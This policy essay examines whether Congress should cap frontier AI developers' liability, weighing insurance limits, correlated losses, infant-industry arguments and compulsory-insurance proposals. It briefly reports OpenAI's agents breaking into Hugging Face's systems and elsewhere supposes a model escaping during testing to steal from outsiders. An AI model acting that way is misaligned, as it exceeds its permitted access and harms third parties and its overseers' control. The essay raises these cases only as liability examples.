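Developers also use contracts to reduce what they could owe. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. According to CSIS, Anthropic and other model providers offer similar terms. The main exception is intellectual property. The large providers promise to cover a customer who is sued, for example, for copyright infringement over a model's output.

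If a retailer pays OpenAI $2 million a year and an AI agent costs the retailer $50 million, the retailer can recover at most $2 million under its contract. That limit binds only customers, so other companies that lost $300 million because of the same agent could recover all of it if they persuaded a court that OpenAI was responsible.

The clause might help OpenAI indirectly. The other companies could sue the retailer instead, and a retailer that lost would probably struggle to recover more than $2 million from OpenAI. A developer's contract therefore protects it most when courts hold the user liable.

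Hugging Face is an example of an injured stranger because it had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. It asked OpenAI for a full log of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing for community defenses. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote its paper that summer. CSIS takes the lack of a contract to mean that Hugging Face had little leverage, but without a contract, no clause limits Hugging Face to a year's fees if it sues. Similarly, the copyright owners who settled with Anthropic for $1.5 billion were not suing over a service they had bought.

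### Why a policy limit is enough to sell insurance

A policy limit restricts what the insurer pays but, unlike a statutory cap, does not change what the company owes its victims. The limit already gives the insurer an upper bound, so the insurer does not need one from Congress, although people sometimes argue that no insurer would cover the risk without it.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets and a $300 million policy causes $10 billion of damage.

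| Rule | Insurer pays | Developer pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $0.3 billion | $9.7 billion | nothing |
| Cap of $2 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.7 billion | $8 billion |
| Cap of $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | nothing | $9.7 billion |

The insurer pays the same amount under every rule, so it has no reason to charge a different price. The kind of sum that measures the nuclear subsidy also gives the insurer's average yearly payment, if L now stands for what the developer owes and K for the policy limit:

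∫ P(L > x) dx, taken from x = 0 to x = K

A cap of C changes P(L > x) only for values of x above C. If the policy limit is $300 million, the sum stops there, so a $15 billion cap does not change it. Only a cap below $300 million would save the insurer anything.

An insurer can end up paying more than the policy limit. Many general liability policies require the insurer to pay for the company's lawyers on top of the limit. In many states, an insurer that unreasonably refuses to settle a case within the limit may also have to pay the whole judgment, even if it exceeds the limit. These obligations can give insurers reason to go to court over coverage. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of claims about social media addiction. A liability cap would reduce the size of the judgments an insurer might have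 to pay, but it wouldn't prevent disputes over who caused the harm or what the policy covers.

The more serious problem is that one event can trigger many policies. Suppose an insurer sells $25 million of cover to each of 1,000 businesses, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of a loss that uses up its policy. On average the insurer pays $250 million a year. If the losses are independent, it pays more than 20 claims, or $500 million, in fewer than two years out of a thousand. But if all 1,000 use the same AI model and a flaw in that model causes losses at all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $25 billion in the other year. The average is the same, but the insurer needs about fifty times as much capital to be safe.

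The limit on each policy doesn't protect the insurer in this example, because it has sold a thousand policies that could all pay out from the same mistake. Kalinich said that insurers can't afford a developer's mistake that becomes 1,000 or 10,000 losses, "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk."

Channeling liability to the developer, so that injured strangers could sue no one else, would greatly reduce the insurer's exposure. The insurer would owe those strangers nothing under the 1,000 businesses' policies, and would be exposed to their claims only through any policy it had sold to the developer. The businesses could still claim for their own losses on other policies. Channeling would also reduce disputes. According to Fasken's *Insurers Could Pull Back from AI Coverage* (2025), responsibility for an AI failure can be spread across developers, model providers, integrators and users, which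 makes it hard to tell who is liable.

Making only the developer liable would also make better use of insurers' existing capacity. Suppose insurers are willing to risk $300 million in total on a single AI event. If a developer, its cloud provider and ten large customers could all be liable, each of the twelve can get about $25 million of cover. If only the developer can be liable, insurers can offer it the full $300 million.

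A cap on only the developer's liability would do none of this. It could even increase the number of policies affected, since victims who couldn't collect more from the developer would look for someone else to sue. A cap on the total that everyone owes for one event, as in nuclear law, would help somewhat. If set at $15 billion, it would reduce the insurer's worst year from $25 billion to $15 billion. But most of the benefit comes from channeling, which Congress could adopt without a cap.

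However, channeling would take away victims' claims on 1,000 businesses and $25 billion of insurance and leave them with a single claim against the developer. That is a good trade for them if the developer has about $237 billion, as Anthropic does, but a terrible one if it is a start-up with $500 million.

### Exclusions and specialist cover in 2026

Insurers can also protect themselves from correlated losses by refusing to cover AI, and in 2026 many took steps to do so. American insurers often use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. The office's exclusions for generative AI became available in January. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions. The Information reported in April that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of the requests from large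 insurers' subsidiaries. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was also working on exclusions for AI agents.

Some AI exclusions are very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A company could lose cover for a claim because the plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the injury.

A filing only gives an insurer the right to use an exclusion. AIG, for example, filed for one and said it had no current plans to use it. The number of filings is therefore a much better measure of how worried insurers are than of how many businesses have lost coverage. CSIS points out that nobody has a national picture, because each state's commissioner sees only that state's filings.

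CSIS also cites a table, adapted from Aon's work, that compares 14 AI risks with eight types of business insurance. Of its 112 combinations, 13 are available, 9 are limited and 90 are excluded. Many of the exclusions would be expected even without AI, since employment insurance, for example, isn't expected to cover patent infringement. Cover for injuries and property damage, the harms that a disaster would cause, was still available under general and product liability policies. But the new standard exclusions apply to general liability policies.

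Specialist insurers are filling part of the gap. Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover per customer for losses from models that perform badly or produce made-up information. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sells up to $50 million if the customer passes an audit of its AI agents and has outsiders test them every quarter. Munich Re agrees on a target error rate with the customer and pays if the model exceeds it. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026.

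These policies mostly suit companies that use AI or sell tools built on it. AXA XL's extension to its cyber policies covers customers that develop or run their own generative models, but not the much larger number that use a service like ChatGPT. A company that controls its model is easier to insure because the insurer can check how the company trained and tested it. By that reasoning, frontier developers should be the easiest to insure, but $50 million of coverage is a sixth of what OpenAI reportedly already has and 5 percent of a $1 billion loss.

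### The nine tests of insurability

Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria in 1982 for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI.

| Criterion | What insurers need | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Hard to judge when nobody has systematically tested the system |
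| Maximum possible loss | A worst case that insurers can afford | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt services on a huge scale |
| Average loss | A moderate cost per incident | Misinformation and regulatory fines can be very expensive |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate the odds | Little data so far, though there should be enough in the medium term |
| Information | A clear view of what the customer is doing | Insurers can't easily check, careless customers may take more risks, and the riskiest want cover most |
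| Premiums | A price that covers costs and that customers can pay | Extra charges for uncertainty may be too much for small firms |
| Coverage limits | Limits high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Harmful or biased content raises ethical objections |
| Legality | Settled law | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing |

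The summary of *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) names maximum possible loss, average loss and information as the biggest problems. The CSIS paper lists the same three in one place but elsewhere replaces average loss with loss frequency. The original study is the better guide, and it is more optimistic about loss frequency, which should become less of a problem as incidents accumulate.

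The Geneva Association calls the study's ratings "inherently subjective." The ratings cover businesses that use generative AI, such as a hospital with a faulty diagnostic tool, so they don't directly measure the risk that a frontier model helps someone make a weapon. But the three main problems are at least as bad for a frontier developer.

Past losses from AI systems that produced false content, infringing content or fakes range from 812 Canadian dollars, which Air Canada paid after its chatbot misled a customer, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion. An insurer can learn very little about the next claim from an average over that range. Insurers also lack information about the models, because developers know far more about them than anyone else does and release some of the most dangerous ones only to selected users. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that restricted releases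 and outdated public tests leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk."

A low policy limit restricts how much an insurer can lose on one policy, but not its total losses if a thousand policyholders claim at once. The nuclear pools faced similar difficulties in 1957 and still sold some cover. Insurers can therefore still cover a risk that fails Berliner's tests of insurability, but the limits will be low.

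### Whether the market will grow

CSIS thinks that insurers' capacity for AI will stay too small for too long, and that the government should help. Brokers also see a shortage, at least for now. But the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted." By CSIS's account, they point out that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyberattacks.

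The first cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s, with narrow cover and very low limits. Insurers then excluded computer-related losses from their ordinary policies and sold separate ones. Large data breaches between 2013 and 2017 gave them the claims data they needed, and cyber insurance became a normal purchase for American companies, with several billion dollars a year in premiums. Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who has advised insurers on AI exclusions, sees insurers doing the same with AI. In Covington's *Who Is Liable When Artificial Intelligence Makes Mistakes* (2026), she calls the exclusions "an opportunity to sell more coverage."

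Many of those making these arguments have something to gain. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed bodies to verify AI systems, sponsored the CSIS paper, which recommends licensing such bodies. Aon makes money by arranging insurance and has OpenAI as a client. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it did not fund his research. The Geneva Association's members would profit from a new line of business, and in its survey more than two-thirds of companies said they would pay at least 10 percent more for cover that included generative AI. The respondents did not actually have to pay, and the association itself calls this willingness to pay "surprisingly high" and advises caution.

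The new specialist policies are evidence for Abraham and Sharkey's view, because insurers launched them without federal help. Insurers can also sometimes price a danger with very little data. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran. According to Trout, this was roughly right, whereas the latest government report at the time gave a figure of 1 in 20,000. He adds that AI should be easier to learn about than nuclear power was, because testers can cheaply attack a working model to see how it fails, which nobody can do to a reactor.

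CSIS replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and that AI is spreading much faster. It also argues that a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software, whereas a flaw in an AI model could affect every company that uses it. This overstates the difference, because ordinary software can also fail at many companies at once. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed its customers' computers around the world and cost tens of billions of dollars. CSIS itself cites the case as an example of correlated loss. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion. Cyber insurance survived both, although Merck and its insurers fought over roughly $1.4 billion of NotPetya losses until January 2024, because the insurers claimed that the attack was an act of war.

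Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about the ordinary claims that businesses using AI will face. There are many thousands of these businesses, their losses are mostly modest, and insurers can learn from each loss, as they did with data breaches. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and the loss that matters most has never happened. Insuring them is much closer to nuclear insurance, where private cover has stagnated. A disaster could also shrink the market. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, and they quickly limited their terrorism cover or stopped selling it.

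Neither side's case requires a liability cap for developers. Nuclear insurance barely grew under a federal liability cap, while cyber insurance grew with no federal limit on what a hacked company could owe its customers.

### The insured share in 1957 and now

In 1957 private insurance made up 11 percent of the $560 million available under the Price-Anderson Act. That percentage overstates how much of a possible loss was insured, because $560 million was a legal limit, not an estimate of the damage from the worst accident. The 1970s forecast of the damage from a major accident is a fairer basis for comparison.

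| Loss | Size | Private cover | Share insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accident, 1970s forecast | $1.7 billion | $140 million | 8% |
| AI loss the size of Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | $300 million | 20% |
| AI loss the size of NotPetya | $10 billion | $300 million | 3% |
| AI catastrophe of $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $300 million | 0.03% |

The AI rows use OpenAI's reported maximum and assume that the insurer would pay the claim. If the policy excludes the cause of the disaster, the insured share is zero. OpenAI's cover would match the 8 percent of the nuclear forecast if the worst AI loss were a little under $4 billion. Anyone who takes engineered pandemics seriously expects a far larger worst case, so frontier AI is probably less well insured than nuclear power was. The cover is also smaller in absolute terms. The nuclear pools' $60 million for a single site would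 be worth more than $500 million today, while OpenAI's $300 million is for the whole company.

But the largest developers can pay for much more damage themselves. If Anthropic caused a loss the size of NotPetya and had no insurance, it could pay the full $10 billion out of its roughly $237 billion in cash and investments. Without a cap, developers can insure themselves in the ordinary sense for losses of up to a few hundred million dollars. Above that, self-insurance mostly means that a rich company would pay with its shareholders' money.

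Self-insurance of this kind is less dependable than an insurance policy. An insurer has to keep reserves to pay claims, but no rule requires Anthropic to keep its $237 billion, and it has promised to spend nearly $900 billion. How much victims could collect would depend on how much of the money was left on the day of the accident.

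## Whether frontier AI fits the infant-industry argument

In debates over tariffs, economists developed tests for when a young industry deserves protection. A tariff helps new domestic producers by making imports more expensive, so consumers pay higher prices. With a liability cap, accident victims bear the cost through unpaid claims. Both policies impose losses now to give the country a stronger industry later, so a cap for AI developers should have to pass the same tests.

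### The tests for tariffs

In 1848 John Stuart Mill accepted temporary tariffs imposed "in hopes of naturalizing a foreign industry." He also required that the industry become viable without protection, according to *When and how should infant industries be protected?* (Melitz 2005). Charles Bastable later added that the industry's net benefits over time had to exceed the cost of protecting it.

Suppose imported steel costs $100 a ton. A country's first mills make it for $140, and their costs fall steadily to $90 over the first million tons. Those tons cost an average of $15 more than imports, so learning costs the country $15 million. After that the mills make 100,000 tons a year and save $10 on each, a permanent saving of $1 million a year. That saving is worth $20 million today at an interest rate of 5 percent, so the mills pass Bastable's test, but at 10 percent it is worth only $10 million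 and they fail. They pass Mill's test at either rate, because they end up cheaper than imports.

Murray Kemp argued in 1960 that this still wasn't enough. If the mills' owners keep the benefit of what they learn, they can borrow the $15 million, take the early losses and collect the later profits without help. They need protection only if competitors can freely use what the first mill paid to learn. Ludwig von Mises, in a passage quoted in Bet On It's *Mises Contra Kealey*, went further, arguing that an industry with large enough advantages would succeed without aid and that aid to any other industry was wasteful. But he left out the spread of lessons to competitors, which can stop a worthwhile industry from starting.

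The tests can disagree because an industry can grow under protection that was not worth providing. The American tinplate industry flourished after a tariff of 1890, and *Did Late Nineteenth Century U.S. Tariffs Promote Infant Industries?* estimates that it would have started about a decade later without the tariff. But the paper also finds that the protection failed a cost-benefit test.

### Who benefits from what AI developers learn

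Some of what AI developers learn clearly reaches other people. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build its GPT models. Rivals hire each other's engineers and can train cheaper models on a leading model's answers. Users gain as well. If a programmer pays $200 a month for a tool that saves her $1,000 of work each month, she gains $800, which the developer has no reason to count when deciding how much to invest.

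So frontier AI partly passes Kemp's test. But knowledge leaks haven't stopped investment, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone raised about $300 billion in 2026. Developers also keep many of their newest training methods secret, which slows the leaks and lets them profit from what they learn. Society might still want more AI research than investors will pay for, but that is an argument for expanding an existing industry. In 1957, the utilities told Congress that without a liability cap there would hardly be a nuclear power industry at all.

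The lessons also cross borders. Melitz assumes for simplicity that domestic companies learn everything from each other and foreign companies learn nothing from them. That assumption fits AI poorly, because anyone in the world can read a published paper or download an open model. Under a US liability cap, Americans injured by an American developer would bear the losses above the cap, while people everywhere would share the knowledge it encouraged. Some of that knowledge is also harmful. A published method for making models better at finding software flaws helps criminals as well as security companies.

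### Whether the industry would outgrow a cap

An industry that already raises money without protection seems to pass Mill's test easily. A defender of the cap could still argue that AI developers are infants in a different sense, because they have plenty of money but neither they nor their insurers can cover worst-case losses. The cap would then last until they could cover them.

It isn't clear that AI developers would ever become able to cover their own risks. The nuclear pool grew with each new reactor, but as AI models become more capable, the damage they could do may grow faster than developers' assets or their insurers' knowledge. If so, the industry will be less able to cover its own risks in ten years than it is now.

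A cap also gives its protection at the wrong time. In Melitz's model, if the learning period is short enough to ignore interest, the best subsidy at any moment is

subsidy per unit = current cost − long-run cost

In the steel example, protection would start at $50 a ton and fall to zero once the mills had finished learning, but a liability cap protects a developer more as its assets grow. When a disaster does more damage than the developer can pay for, the cap saves its owners W − C, the developer's collectible assets minus the cap. With a $15 billion cap, the owners save nothing if the developer has $10 billion, $35 billion if it has $50 billion, and $222 billion if it has Anthropic's $237 billion.

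### Adding up the gains and losses

Bastable's test requires a comparison of the extra AI development that a cap would bring with the extra harm it would cause. Let ΔI be the extra investment each year, s the benefit to outsiders from each extra dollar, Δp the rise in the yearly probability of a disaster and L the damage. Then

net gain = s × ΔI − Δp × L

For the trillion-dollar developer described earlier, with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the cap was worth about 0.03 percent of the company's value a year. Suppose the developer invests $50 billion a year and would invest 10 percent more if its investors accepted a return one percentage point lower. The cap would then add about $150 million in investment a year. If outsiders gained 50 cents from each extra dollar, they would gain $75 million a year.

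The formula leaves out the $285 million a year that victims lose on average, because the owners gain the same amount. A government might reasonably give more weight to an injured family's dollar than to a shareholder's, but even if it weighs them equally, the margin is thin. If the cap made the developer slightly less careful, and the yearly chance of disaster rose from 100 to 108 in 100,000, the extra harm would average $80 million a year and the cap would fail the test.

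These inputs are invented, and the answer would change if s, the gain to the rest of society from each extra dollar spent on AI, were much larger. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer might put s at $10 rather than 50 cents, and the extra investment would then be worth $1.5 billion a year. At that value, the cap would pass the test unless it more than doubled the chance of disaster. Disagreements about a cap may therefore come from different estimates of s.

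### Why a cap rewards the wrong thing

Robert Baldwin objected in 1969 that a tariff may not fix the problem that justified it. If one mill pays to develop a better furnace and its rivals copy it, a tariff raises the price of the copiers' steel as well as the inventor's. The inventor still pays for research that its rivals get for free, so it has no more reason to do it than before. Melitz notes that Baldwin's point leads toward policies that deal directly with how companies create and spread knowledge.

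The same objection applies to a liability cap. If the reason to help AI developers is that their research benefits others, the government can pay for the research or the computing it requires. A cap most benefits developers that are rich and likely to cause a disaster, whether or not anyone else learns from their research.

Suppose three developers could each cause a $100 billion disaster, and Congress is choosing between a $15 billion liability cap and a 20 percent subsidy for published research.

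| Developer | Collectible assets | Yearly chance of disaster | Published research per year | Value of the cap per year | Value of the subsidy per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, careful and open about its research | $100 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $2 billion | $8.5 million | $400 million |
| Large, careless and secretive | $100 billion | 1 in 100 | nothing | $850 million | nothing |
| Small, careful and open about its research | $0.5 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | nothing | $20 million |

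The careless developer gets a hundred times as much from the cap as the careful one of the same size, without teaching others anything. Companies may abuse a research subsidy by relabeling ordinary work as research or publishing papers that nobody needs. But a badly run subsidy mostly wastes money, and it doesn't pay a company more for being dangerous.

### The cost to the Treasury

A cap does have one advantage over a subsidy, since it needs no public money up front. Melitz accepts that a government may be unable to afford subsidies, and that the taxes that fund them do some economic damage. In his model, an import quota can even work better than a subsidy, because its protection fades automatically as the industry learns. With a subsidy, officials have to keep cutting the amount, and they may misjudge the pace or give in to lobbying.

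Although a policy that looks worse in theory can work better in practice, a liability cap's protection doesn't fade, and the sum it keeps off the budget is fairly small. The trillion-dollar developer gains $285 million a year on average, and Congress could give it a research grant of that size without much strain. If Congress wouldn't vote for the grant, it is hard to see why accident victims should provide the same benefit by giving up compensation.

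The cap might not spare the Treasury after a disaster, either. If victims were left with $985 billion of unpaid losses, Congress would come under heavy pressure to compensate them.

### China's alternative

Some people would accept a badly aimed policy if it helped the United States stay ahead of China. If the first country to build much more capable AI gains a lasting military or economic advantage, even a small increase in speed could be worth a lot. CSIS describes the rivalry partly as a contest over liability and insurance, won by the country whose companies can use AI without bearing the leftover risk themselves.

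China has tried to expand insurance for companies that develop new technology. In March 2026 four agencies, including the Ministry of Science and Technology, published 20 measures on this "sci-tech insurance." They promised "dedicated sci-tech insurance products" for AI and other fields, as translated in Trivium China's *MoST calls on insurance industry to support innovation* (2026). According to CSIS, the plan includes a national system of risk reserves, with pilots in three regions around Beijing, Shanghai and the southern cities near Hong Kong. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to boost high-quality development of sci-tech insurance* (2026) reports that insurers are also supposed to offer small technology companies simpler and cheaper policies. Premiums for sci-tech insurance grew 44 percent in 2025, compared with about 7.4 percent for the whole insurance industry.

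Most of the cover is for the innovator's own losses. China Daily's *每日一词* (2026), an explainer on the term, lists spending on failed research, the cost of bringing inventions to market and patent infringement. It mentions no limit on what a company owes to people it injures.

Chinese insurers have also formed a pool much like the American nuclear pools of 1957. Thirteen of them set it up in Shenzhen in May 2026, with separate groups for large AI models, computing and uses such as self-driving cars, according to *共保体加速落地* (薛, 2026) in the China Securities Journal. An executive at the reinsurer China Re told the newspaper that one insurer can't easily cover even a computing center, because it has very expensive equipment in one place, it could owe customers and others for an interruption, and a cyberattack could spread through it.

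The pool's future coverage is uncertain. In November it published a white paper on making AI risks insurable. 金融界's *深圳福田13家财险机构联合发起 全国首个人工智能产业保险共同体成立* (2026) describes its target as risks that insurers "dare not or cannot" cover, which suggests that much of the insurance doesn't exist yet. Dong Shaopeng, a researcher at Renmin University, said steady funding and sound pricing models "remain real tests," according to People's Daily Online's *China rolls out 20 measures to boost sci-tech insurance*.

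CSIS warns against copying the Chinese system, which relies on state-controlled insurers and faces few lawsuits. Even so, China's plan adds money to pay for losses, whereas a liability cap alone reduces what victims can recover.

The China argument supports a cap only if the cap would make American developers noticeably faster. They already raise so much money that computing, power and staff seem to limit them more than fear of lawsuits does. If Congress wants them to move faster, it can speed up power connections or buy more AI services. Chinese laboratories would also learn from faster American research, which would shrink any lead the cap created.

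### Forty years of protection for rocket launches

International competition is also a reason that can be cited indefinitely, since there will probably always be a foreign rival. American rocket companies have cited it to keep a protection that Congress first granted in 1988. Price-Anderson, which began with a ten-year term, is now set to last 108 years in total.

The launch protection is an indemnity rather than a cap. Under the rules described in the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates the largest loss it reasonably expects from a launch. The company must show that it can pay that much, up to $500 million for harm to outsiders, usually by buying insurance. The government may then pay successful claims above the required amount, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. If a company had $100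 million of insurance and its rocket did $1 billion of damage in 1989, its insurers would have paid $100 million and the government up to $900 million. But the government pays only if Congress has approved the money, according to PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, a summary of the statute.

Congress set up indemnification for commercial launch companies in 1988 partly because two space treaties already made the United States liable for damage that their rockets do to other countries. That reason doesn't apply to AI. But Congress also wanted to help a new industry emerge, and it has extended the program's expiration date "many times," according to SpacePolicyOnline's *SASC Tees Up Extension of FAA Learning Period and Third Party Indemnification*.

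In 2004 Congress extended the indemnity by five years. An official of the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, told Satellite News that launch companies were "in a much better position now than we were in 1988" (*Launch Indemnification Extended Another Five Years*, 2004). He also said that no American commercial launch had ever failed catastrophically, but that the industry "would probably wither" without some sharing of risk. Some later extensions lasted only a year, and Resources' *Space Launch Risk Redux* described indemnification as becoming an "annual rite of winter." In 2013 the House passed a one-year extension by 376 votes to 5, after its sponsor argued that other countries gave similar protection and that American companies needed it to compete. A 2015 bill extended the indemnity to 2025, as Satnews' *Satellite Industry Association Commends US House Of Representatives*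 (2015) reported, and a defense bill later extended it to September 2028, according to SpaceNews.

By then the protection will be forty years old. American companies carried out 154 launches in 2024, nearly 60 percent of the world's total, and SpaceX accounted for about five in six American launches. Yet when former officials proposed charging launch companies fees to help pay for their regulator, many in the business objected that fees would burden a "nascent" industry, according to the Congressional Research Service.

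A supporter of the indemnity could call it a success, because the industry matured and, as of 2013, no accident had been serious enough for the government to pay. But federal customers also helped the industry grow, so nobody can say how much of the growth came from the indemnity. A 1998 law requires agencies to buy launches from American companies in most cases, and launches of US government satellites accounted for 22 percent of the world's launch revenue in 2024.

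Launch companies' liability protection has an expiration date, which has given Congress regular chances to end it, but Congress never has. The companies that benefit ask for each renewal, and renewing costs the government nothing unless there is a major accident. A cap for AI would be even easier to renew, because the government would never owe anything under it. Ending the protection once a company reaches a certain size would work better than setting a date. For example, a cap could lapse for any developer with more than $10 billion in collectible assets, but that would exclude Anthropic and Google from the start.

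### Small companies and open models

Some AI developers are young, such as a company with twenty engineers and one product. A liability cap in the billions would barely help them, since they can't lose more than they have. The shield in Illinois's SB 3444 would not have protected most of them, because it covered only the largest models.

A small company's problems are usually more ordinary, such as a customer that won't sign a contract with an uninsured supplier. Wei Li, a finance professor at Renmin University, told 薛 that governments should support technology insurance with subsidies and tax breaks. At 3 percent a year, $10 million of cover would cost a start-up $300,000. Paying half that premium for 1,000 start-ups would cost a government $150 million a year, about half of what a $15 billion cap gives the single trillion-dollar developer on average. AI premiums might well be higher than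 3 percent, and insurers might raise their prices to capture some of the subsidy.

Better information would also help small companies more than large ones, which have their own data and lawyers. CSIS wants the federal government to run an anonymous database of AI incidents, modeled on the one pilots use to report near misses, so that insurers can learn what usually goes wrong. A Connecticut law passed in 2026 will let the state license up to five organizations to verify AI systems from July 2027, and courts will give their findings a defined weight as evidence. A start-up with no reputation could show these findings to a customer or an insurer, if it could afford the audit.

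Developers of open models have the best claim to help under Kemp's test. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can use and improve the model without paying, so outsiders get most of the benefit. The company can't monitor or withdraw modified copies, but it may still be sued if a criminal uses one. It could reasonably decide that publishing isn't worth the risk, even if the public would gain from it.

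But a cap would be a poor answer here too. It would most help the very large companies that release some of the open models, and would do almost nothing for a university group with few assets. A grant for publishing a useful model would reward the benefit directly. The government could also pay for outside testing before release, which matters more for open models because nobody can take the weights back afterward.

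## Safety incentives and proposals that pair a cap with compulsory cover

In the cost-benefit example, the costs of a $15 billion cap exceeded its benefits if it raised the yearly chance of a disaster from 100 to 108 in 100,000. An increase of that size is plausible, because limiting a developer's liability gives it less reason to pay for safety. The more careful proposals for a cap therefore add compulsory insurance, in the hope that insurers will make developers take the precautions that the cap discourages.

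### Care and scale

Economists distinguish the care a company takes from its level of activity. Trout explains this with driving, where care is how cautiously someone drives each mile and activity is how many miles they drive. An AI developer takes care by testing a model before release or watching for misuse. Its activity is how many models it trains and how widely it sells them.

Liability can affect both. Suppose a developer could double its sales of a risky model and make another $300 million a year, but the extra use would raise the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from 0.1% to 0.15%. The extra harm would average $500 million a year. A developer that had to pay for all of it would not expand, but one that could lose only $300 billion would expect to pay an extra $150 million a year and would expand.

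That assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a developer that took proper care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to count them when deciding how much to sell.

Decisions about care work in a similar way. Let L be the damage, C the cap and W the developer's collectible assets, as before. A safety measure that costs k a year and cuts the yearly chance of disaster by Δp pays for itself if

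k < Δp × min(L, C, W)

Here are three invented measures that a developer could add one after another.

| Measure | Cost per year | Yearly chance of disaster | Worth buying if the developer could lose more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5 million | Falls from 100 to 50 in 100,000 | $10 billion |
| Second | $40 million | Falls from 50 to 25 in 100,000 | $160 billion |
| Third | $100 million | Falls from 25 to 5 in 100,000 | $500 billion |

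If the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, society should want all three. Even the third prevents an average of $200 million of harm a year for $100 million. But a developer with $2 billion would buy none of them. It is judgment-proof beyond that $2 billion, so halving the risk saves it only $1 million a year.

### Where a cap does harm and where insurance helps

A developer with $300 billion would buy the first two measures. With a $15 billion cap, it would drop the second, saving $40 million a year but adding $250 million a year to the average harm. The cap would not change the small developer's decision, because that developer has less than $15 billion.

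Suppose Congress sets the cap at $20 billion and requires every developer to carry $20 billion of insurance, about the most that commercial insurers could supply. If premiums match average losses, the small developer pays $20 million a year, or $10 million if it adopts the first safety measure. The $10 million saving gives it a reason to adopt the measure, which costs $5 million. Its victims could also collect $20 billion instead of $2 billion.

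The same law has the opposite effect on the large developer. Its victims could collect $280 billion less than before, and it would drop the second measure because that measure would cut its premium by only $5 million. So compulsory insurance restores the incentives of a company whose assets are below the cap, but it can't fully replace the incentives that the cap removes from a company whose assets are far above it.

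Even the small developer's improvement depends on the insurer noticing the safety measure and lowering the premium. If the insurer charged $20 million with or without the measure, the insurance would compensate more victims without preventing any accidents.

There is some evidence that real companies behave like the small developer. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong signs of the judgment-proof effect, including Judson Boomhower's work on drilling, which Trout also cites as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. In theory a poor company could also take too much care, because the money it spends on precautions would otherwise go to its victims after an accident. But this matters little for very rare disasters, since the company will probably never face the victims' claims.

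The example counts only damages. If a disaster would also destroy the large developer's $700 billion business, the developer would have $715 billion at stake even under the cap. It would then buy all three measures, so the cap would not make it less safe.

How much a developer stands to lose from an accident depends partly on whom it hurts. Trout argues that markets punish companies mainly for accidents that hurt their own customers. If an AI coding tool crashes its customers' systems, they can stop paying for it. But if a model escapes during testing and steals from people who aren't customers, customers who still find the product useful have less reason to leave.

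### Trout's 2024 proposal

Trout makes the fullest case for pairing a cap with insurance in the 2024 paper where he also warned of prohibitive premiums. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, an AI safety group, supported the work. He proposed that frontier developers have limited, strict and exclusive liability for "Critical AI Occurrences," events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. A statute could define these events by the amount of damage, the type of weapon or technical failure involved, or whether they hit critical infrastructure.

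Strict liability would remove most of the developer's defenses, although the developer could still argue that the claimant had caused the harm or failed to limit it. Trout thinks developers can usually prevent accidents more cheaply than users can, especially as models become more autonomous. Exclusive liability, also called channeling, would let insurers concentrate their capacity on one company.

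Trout gives several reasons for making insurance compulsory. Developers that couldn't pay for a catastrophe have too little reason to buy cover voluntarily. A mandate would stop safer developers from opting out and leaving insurers with only the most dangerous ones. Trout also suspects that the developers who succeed will be those who most underestimate the danger, because they will move fastest. A yearly premium would make them pay now for a remote cost they would otherwise ignore.

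Trout's most ambitious reason is that insurers could act as private regulators. With almost no past losses to learn from, they would have to study how models fail. They would probably also have to pool their money, and insurers in a pool can share the cost of safety research because they don't compete with each other. He expects insurers to inspect and advise developers, and even to lobby for stricter rules.

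Trout recognizes that a cap might encourage carelessness. But he argues that bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose, so Congress can improve on the present situation by setting the cap "well above the expected solvency of liable parties" and requiring insurance. He adds that a cap much higher than, for example, $200 billion would probably reduce activity without making companies more careful.

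### Whether the cap can exceed a developer's assets

In 2024 it was easy to imagine a cap larger than any AI start-up's assets. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion in early 2025, according to Trout's later article, and OpenAI about $300 billion. Anthropic is now worth about $1.5 trillion and OpenAI about $1.25 trillion.

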